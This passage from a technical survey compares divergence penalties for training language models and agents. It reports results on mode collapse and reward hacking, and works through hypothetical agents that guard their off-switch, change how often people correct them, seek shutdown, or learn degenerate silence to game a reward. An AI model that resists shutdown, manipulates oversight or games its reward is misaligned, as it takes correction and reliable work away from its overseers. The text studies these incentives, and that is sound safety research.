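Results on the more realistic tasks were modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against an automatic judge of quality and scored it with a second judge. MARA with reverse KL scored 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, the method that MARA modified, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 with RLOO and 4.14 with MARA, with a standard error of about 0.24. A measure of variety in meaning fell slightly, from 0.192 to 0.186.

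In a drug discovery task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. The standard method scored higher on a measure of how many broadly different structures these included (67 compared with 59). On a second drug discovery task, MARA again found more molecules, and both methods scored about the same on the structural measure.

### Separating the target from the divergence

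The two explanations are partly about different things, since GX-Chen and colleagues vary the direction of the KL penalty between the trained model and the base model, while Kruszewski and colleagues vary the divergence between the trained model and the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward minus a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL to a fixed target, so their finding that a KL penalty in either direction can lead to collapse does not contradict the results with α-divergences.

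In Dymetman's experiment, the target keeps nearly all the variety of the filtered model as β falls, but the trained model does not, so the target's shape cannot be the cause of the lost variety. The larger Lean experiments support this conclusion. Every α-divergence run had the same target, but lowering α from 0.999 to 0.25 raised the number of theorems solved from 163 to 177.

But the Lean experiments also support GX-Chen and colleagues. Adding a penalty with β = 0.1 to GRPO raised the number of theorems solved from 162 to 174, nearly as large a difference. The penalty gave the model a varied target instead of only a reward to maximise.

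This second comparison is harder to interpret, because the model trained with the penalty stopped far from its target. At β = 0.1 the target multiplies the odds of a valid proof by 22,000. Even for a theorem that the base model proves once in 256 attempts, about 99 per cent of the target's proofs are valid. A model that matched this target on the 173 theorems the base model could solve would have a pass@1 of about 86 per cent, but the trained model reached only 60.7 per cent. The test theorems were not in its training data, which may explain part of the shortfall. The trained model's proofs may be varied more because it stayed close to the base model than because it matched the target. GX-Chen and colleagues also mention that the way GRPO estimates its penalty may make it a forward KL penalty.

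Kruszewski and colleagues leave open how a lower α helps. It may change which of the available models is best, or the path training takes towards the same model. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model then stays more varied than one trained at a high α throughout, the path matters. Dymetman's result with a moderate β as the starting point suggests it does, at least in very small models.

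A third method adds little to the dispute. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL. They add a term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative preferences among the answers in each sampled group towards a Boltzmann distribution over their rewards. On a benchmark of difficult optimisation problems presented as images, the model's solutions reached 43.1 per cent of the quality of a reference solver's, compared with 38.4 per cent for GRPO.

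Li and colleagues describe the new term as an approximation to forward KL, but it minimises squared differences, and only among answers the model has just produced. Without the GRPO objective, the term scored 38.5, almost the same as GRPO. The full method also had lower entropy than GRPO during training, so its better solutions are not clear evidence that it preserved more variety.

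## Objectives that weaken or bound the aversion

The milder divergences that preserved variety in language models also limit the penalty for an excluded outcome, so an agent using them might be less likely to take drastic precautions. A designer can similarly limit the penalty by keeping reverse KL and changing the target.

### Flooring the target

The simplest change mixes the target with a broad distribution u, which gives every outcome some probability:

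p_floor(x) = (1 − w) p(x) + w u(x)

Flooring mixes the target with a distribution u, which gets a small weight w, such as 0.01. Every outcome x then has a probability of at least w u(x), so its penalty is at most ln(1/(w u(x))). With w = 0.01 and u uniform over ten outcomes, the limit is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. An agent that already matched the original target loses little, because flooring raises reverse KL by at most −ln(1 − w), or about 0.01 nats in this example.

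A floor can also make the target represent the designer's goal less accurately. Suppose the designer of the heating system mixes its Gaussian target with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution between −50°C and 150°C. The penalty for the fire at 120°C is then only 9 nats larger than the penalty for the ideal temperature, instead of 5,000. But the penalties for the fire and for a room at 25°C now differ by less than 0.03 nats, so the agent hardly prefers the room to the fire. An agent that could match this target exactly would also pick a random temperature from that range one time in a hundred.

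Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, ran into a related problem when training GPT-2, a small language model, to write texts containing a chosen word. Reverse KL was infinite for a target that excluded all texts without the word, so they used it only with a tilted target. One word, "Wikileaks", appeared in about 8 of every million texts from the base model. At β = 0.1, only 15 per cent of the texts in a tilted target would contain it, and the rest would be texts the designer did not want.

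The limit also depends on how finely the designer divides outcomes. If u is uniform over all texts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 1,087 nats, which is so large that it hardly restricts the aversion.

### Charging a lasting state once

Setting a minimum for the target's probabilities at each time step does little about penalties that add up over many steps. In the off-switch example, the agent guarded its switch because the target gave "off" a probability of 10^-9 at each of 1,000 steps. Raising that probability to a floor of 10^-3 lowers the total penalty for staying off from 20,700 nats to 6,900. Guarding still gains about 62 nats, far more than its 9.2-nat penalty. The agent would stop guarding only if the target gave "off" a probability of more than a quarter at every step.

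A target over whole trajectories can avoid the repetition by making "off" nearly certain once the agent is off. Guarding then gains only 0.14 nats, as it did when the target penalised shutdown once. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into one term for each step:

KL(q||p) = Σ_t E_q[ KL( q(x_t|history) || p(x_t|history) ) ]

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to text, with one term per token. In the off-switch example, only the term for the moment of shutdown is large.

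The designer now has to decide what should follow every lasting event. Suppose the target treats a burst pipe like a shutdown and gives a probability of 0.999 to the water still flowing at the next step. The penalty is one nat for letting it flow for 1,000 steps and 6.9 nats for turning it off immediately, so the agent has a reason to leave it running.

Trajectory-level divergences are also harder to optimise. The chain rule averages over histories that the agent produces, so changing its policy also changes which histories enter the average. Sampled estimates of this effect can vary widely, so *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* replaces the divergence with a simpler approximation.

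### Giving shutdown a share of the target

A designer can also decide how often shutdown or human correction should happen and write that share into the target, like the 5 per cent that removed the agent's reason to guard its switch. Go and colleagues used targets of this kind for language models:

p(x) = base(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z

Here φ(x) is 1 if the event happens in x and 0 otherwise. To change the event's probability from b under the base distribution to m, the designer sets λ to logit(m) − logit(b). For example, raising the probability of shutdown from 10^-9 to 5 per cent requires a λ of 17.8. The relative probabilities of all other outcomes stay the same.

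The method also works with scores. In one test, Go and colleagues tried to make GPT-2's texts about Muslims as favourable, on average, as its texts about Christians. The ratio of the two average scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80, so training closed less than half of the gap.

A fixed share gives the agent a reason to change how often people correct it if they do not behave as the designer expected. Suppose the target says that people correct the agent in 5 per cent of runs, but they do so in 20 per cent. The mismatch adds 0.14 nats per run, or 14 nats over 100 independent runs. The agent would therefore accept a 9.2-nat penalty for an action that brings corrections down to 5 per cent. If people correct the agent in only 1 per cent of runs, it has a weaker reason to provoke corrections, because the mismatch adds only 2.5 nats over 100 runs.

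The designer could instead specify only what the agent should do once someone presses the switch, and leave the frequency of presses out of the divergence. The agent then has no direct reason to change that frequency, but it still prefers whichever situation is easier to match. If its normal work stays 2 nats from the target and it can match the shutdown instructions perfectly, being switched off improves its score by 2 nats, which gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

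### Comparing divergences on one mistake

Suppose an agent matches its target except that, 1 per cent of the time, it produces an outcome the target excludes. Reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL is −ln 0.99, or 0.0101 nats, because every outcome the target allows happens 1 per cent less often than under the target.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

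JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the agent's distribution q and the target p with their average, m. If the agent gives probability 0.01 to an outcome the target excludes, m gives it 0.005, so ln(q/m) is ln 2, the largest value it can take. If the agent matches the target's proportions on all other outcomes, the divergence is 0.0035 nats and the total variation distance is 0.01.

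The raw numbers are hard to compare because each divergence also scales other mistakes differently. The last column of the table therefore shows how far an agent that should choose left and right equally often would distort that split to remove the 1 per cent risk completely.

| Divergence | 1% on the excluded outcome | Always the excluded outcome | Split accepted to remove the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
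| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | any |
| Reverse KL, target gives 10^-9 instead of zero | 0.151 | 20.7 | 77:23 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.0201 | 4 | 60:40 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.69 | 58:42 |
| Forward KL | 0.0101 | infinite | 57:43 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 | 51:49 |

Forward KL becomes infinite in the third column only because the agent never produces any outcome with positive probability under the target. Under every divergence in the table, all outcomes with a target probability of exactly zero have the same penalty. A designer therefore cannot penalize a catastrophe more than a nuisance by choosing a bounded divergence if the target excludes both.

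The α-divergences that Kruszewski and colleagues used to train theorem provers let a designer choose a penalty between the two directions of KL. If excluded outcomes are rare, their penalty is about twice the forward KL penalty at α = 0.5 and ten times at α = 0.9. (*APO* (2025) and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) number the scale in the opposite direction, with reverse KL at 0.)

Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the effect with a target of (0.5, 0, 0.5). One policy, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), covers both permitted outcomes equally but produces the excluded one 34 per cent of the time. Another, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), is lopsided but produces the excluded outcome only 10 per cent of the time. Forward KL favours the even policy, which has a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57 for the lopsided one. At α = 0.5 the lopsided policy has the lower divergence, 0.58 against 0.75, and at α = 0.9 the gap widens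 to 1.33 against 3.47.

### What happened when researchers changed the divergence

Go and colleagues made the first broad comparison in this line of work, testing four divergences on thirteen tasks. In a task that rewarded positive sentiment, reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied texts. Training with it brought the model closest to the target in reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Forward KL produced texts that were more varied but less positive. Jensen–Shannon usually balanced the two goals well. The methods ranked about the same as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

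Go and colleagues also found that, in the task with the chosen words, training with forward KL left the model further from the target than the other methods did, even as measured by forward KL. They suspected that the cause was the training signal, which becomes very large when the model gives a text a much lower probability than the target does.

Later work mostly supports this picture. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) finds that, as a penalty for image generators, reverse KL suppresses overproduced outputs too strongly, forward KL too weakly, and Jensen–Shannon to a degree between the two. *CRISP* (2026), on training a model to reason more briefly, shows that a weak divergence can fail outright. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test was 95.7 per cent with reverse KL but fell to 5.7 per cent with forward KL, as the model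 wrote until it reached the length limit. Training with Jensen–Shannon was stable.

*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) examines when the choice between forward and reverse KL matters in distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. Close to the target, both push the learner in nearly the same direction. If the learner starts far away, the choice can matter even when it is able to match the target.

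A weighted version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence moves from one direction of KL to the other as its weight changes. In a test on a small model, the learner's entropy varied smoothly with the weight early in training, but after training it dropped abruptly at a certain weight. A designer who weakens the aversion a little may therefore see either almost no change in behaviour or a large one.

### Why some researchers want a harsher penalty

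The chi-squared divergence penalises improbable outcomes more severely than reverse KL:

χ²(q||p) = E_q[ q(x)/p(x) ] − 1

Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the target's, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If an agent produces an event 1 per cent of the time and the target gives it a probability of 10^-9, the ratio is 10 million and its logarithm is 16.1. Chi-squared is then about 100,000, compared with 0.151 nats for reverse KL. Lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent cuts chi-squared to about 1,000, so an agent minimising chi-squared has a much stronger motive to prevent the event than one minimising reverse KL.

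Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, nevertheless recommend chi-squared, because they want to prevent reward hacking. This happens when an agent earns a high score on an imperfect "proxy" reward while doing badly by the true reward that the designer had in mind. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions of a trusted base policy. They then prove a lower limit on how much the agent improves on that policy:

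true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)χ² ) ]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they visit. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the agent might be doing harm.

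Chi-squared fits this problem because a correlation barely constrains the reward in rare states. With r = 0.8, a state that the base policy visits one time in a million could have a true reward 600 standard deviations lower than the proxy suggests. An agent that spent 1 per cent of its time there could lose 6 standard deviations of reward. The square-root term in the formula is also 6, while reverse KL is only 0.08 nats.

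Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states a policy visits as well as the actions it chooses in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy chose actions close to the base policy's, usually giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four environments. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight.

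| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | χ² on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing visited states, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared mattered most in the gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes. In a test with a language model, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

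A harsh penalty can also block good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looks for penalty weights under which a policy trained on the true reward would rank above both a safe base policy and a reward-hacking one. For one type of agent with a chi-squared penalty, it found such weights in all ten runs in one gridworld and in none of the runs in three others.

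Chi-squared is also hard to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the usual method, which trains a classifier to estimate the logarithm of the ratio and then takes the exponential. An error of 2.3 in that logarithm makes the estimated ratio wrong by a factor of ten.

### The price of a bounded penalty

Limiting the penalty weakens the agent's motive for drastic prevention, but it also weakens its aversion to causing a real catastrophe. In the earlier example, the penalty was 27.6 nats for injuring the person at the switch and 20.7 for a single shutdown, so the agent would not injure anyone even to avoid certain shutdown. If the designer raises every probability below 10^-3 to 10^-3, both penalties become 6.9 nats and the agent is indifferent between the two outcomes. It would also cause the injury for any gain above 6.9 nats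 elsewhere. Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar weakness because it cannot exceed 0.69 nats. An agent whose outcomes do not overlap with its target's is already at that maximum, so adding a catastrophe cannot make its score worse.

A selective floor avoids part of the problem. The designer can raise the target probability of shutdown, correction and other tolerable interruptions, and leave injury at 10^-12. This requires the designer to list what to tolerate. Unforeseen events keep their low probabilities, which is the safer default for disasters, but the agent may also put great effort into preventing harmless events that the designer left off the list.

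Some experimental evidence supports keeping a strong aversion to harmful outputs. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports on training models to refuse harmful requests as reliably in less common languages as in widely used ones. On one test, attacks on Qwen-3-8B succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time after training with reverse KL, 10.9 per cent with Jensen–Shannon and 12.8 per cent with forward KL. Reverse KL also did best on the other test and with a second model, though the differences were a few percentage points at most. A model that only writes text also cannot take the drastic precautions that make strong aversion worrying.

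Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a theoretical reason to prefer KL to total variation, a milder measure. They consider an agent that maximises an imperfect reward but must stay within a set distance of a trusted policy. Under a total variation limit, the agent makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the flawed reward. A limit of 0.01 lets it move 1 per cent of its probability to the highest-reward behaviour, even if the trusted policy would never behave that way. Under any finite limit on reverse KL, the agent cannot do anything that has zero probability under the trusted policy.

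### When the low probabilities are wrong

Cohen and colleagues mainly argue that this protection fails in practice because designers have only a model that learned to imitate the trusted policy, such as the base model of a chatbot. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent because of its uncertainty. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Reverse KL therefore protects against an outcome only if the target correctly gives it a low probability.

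An imitator that reasons carefully about its uncertainty has this problem in every new situation. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many possible models of human behaviour, weighted by their plausibility. Averaging puts an unintended floor under the target's probabilities. If a model with weight w gives an action probability v, the average gives it at least wv, so the agent's penalty for the action cannot exceed ln(1/(wv)).

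Cohen and colleagues' proof pairs every model of human behaviour with a slightly longer program. The longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and predicts reward-maximising actions from then on. No past data can distinguish the two. The imitator halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the change takes 30 bits to describe, switching to near-optimal pursuit of reward adds at most 21 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent runs. More training data would help only by including simple events that had not happened before, and these provably run out extraordinarily slowly.

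One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. When its total divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and an empty reply reliably earned a neutral score of 0.5. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations 89 per cent of the time.

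The agent used most of its 20-nat limit on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. A trajectory-level target treats shutdown the same way, with a large penalty at the start and little afterwards, but here the lasting state is one nobody wanted. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agent stayed silent at least as often, although its average divergence per token was lower.

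Even with a limit of 10 nats, the agent sent many empty messages. That limit lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. But the experiment leaves a large part of the theory untested. Silence is poor teaching but not a catastrophe, and the result does not show that the strategies with the highest rewards are usually simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run.

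One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the pessimistic probability is zero, so an agent with finite divergence from the imitator can never take that action. As long as one of the models is correct, limiting the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator also limits its divergence from the people being imitated, because the first divergence is at least as large as the second.

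The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the target assigns the remainder to asking a human for help. This remainder depends on how much the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the remainders have a finite sum over all time. That would still allow about 2,000 requests in the first million steps if the remainder fell as one over the square root of the number of steps. Nobody has built a practical version. The pessimism also makes the agent less capable, because a single plausible model that wrongly excludes a useful action is enough to forbid it.
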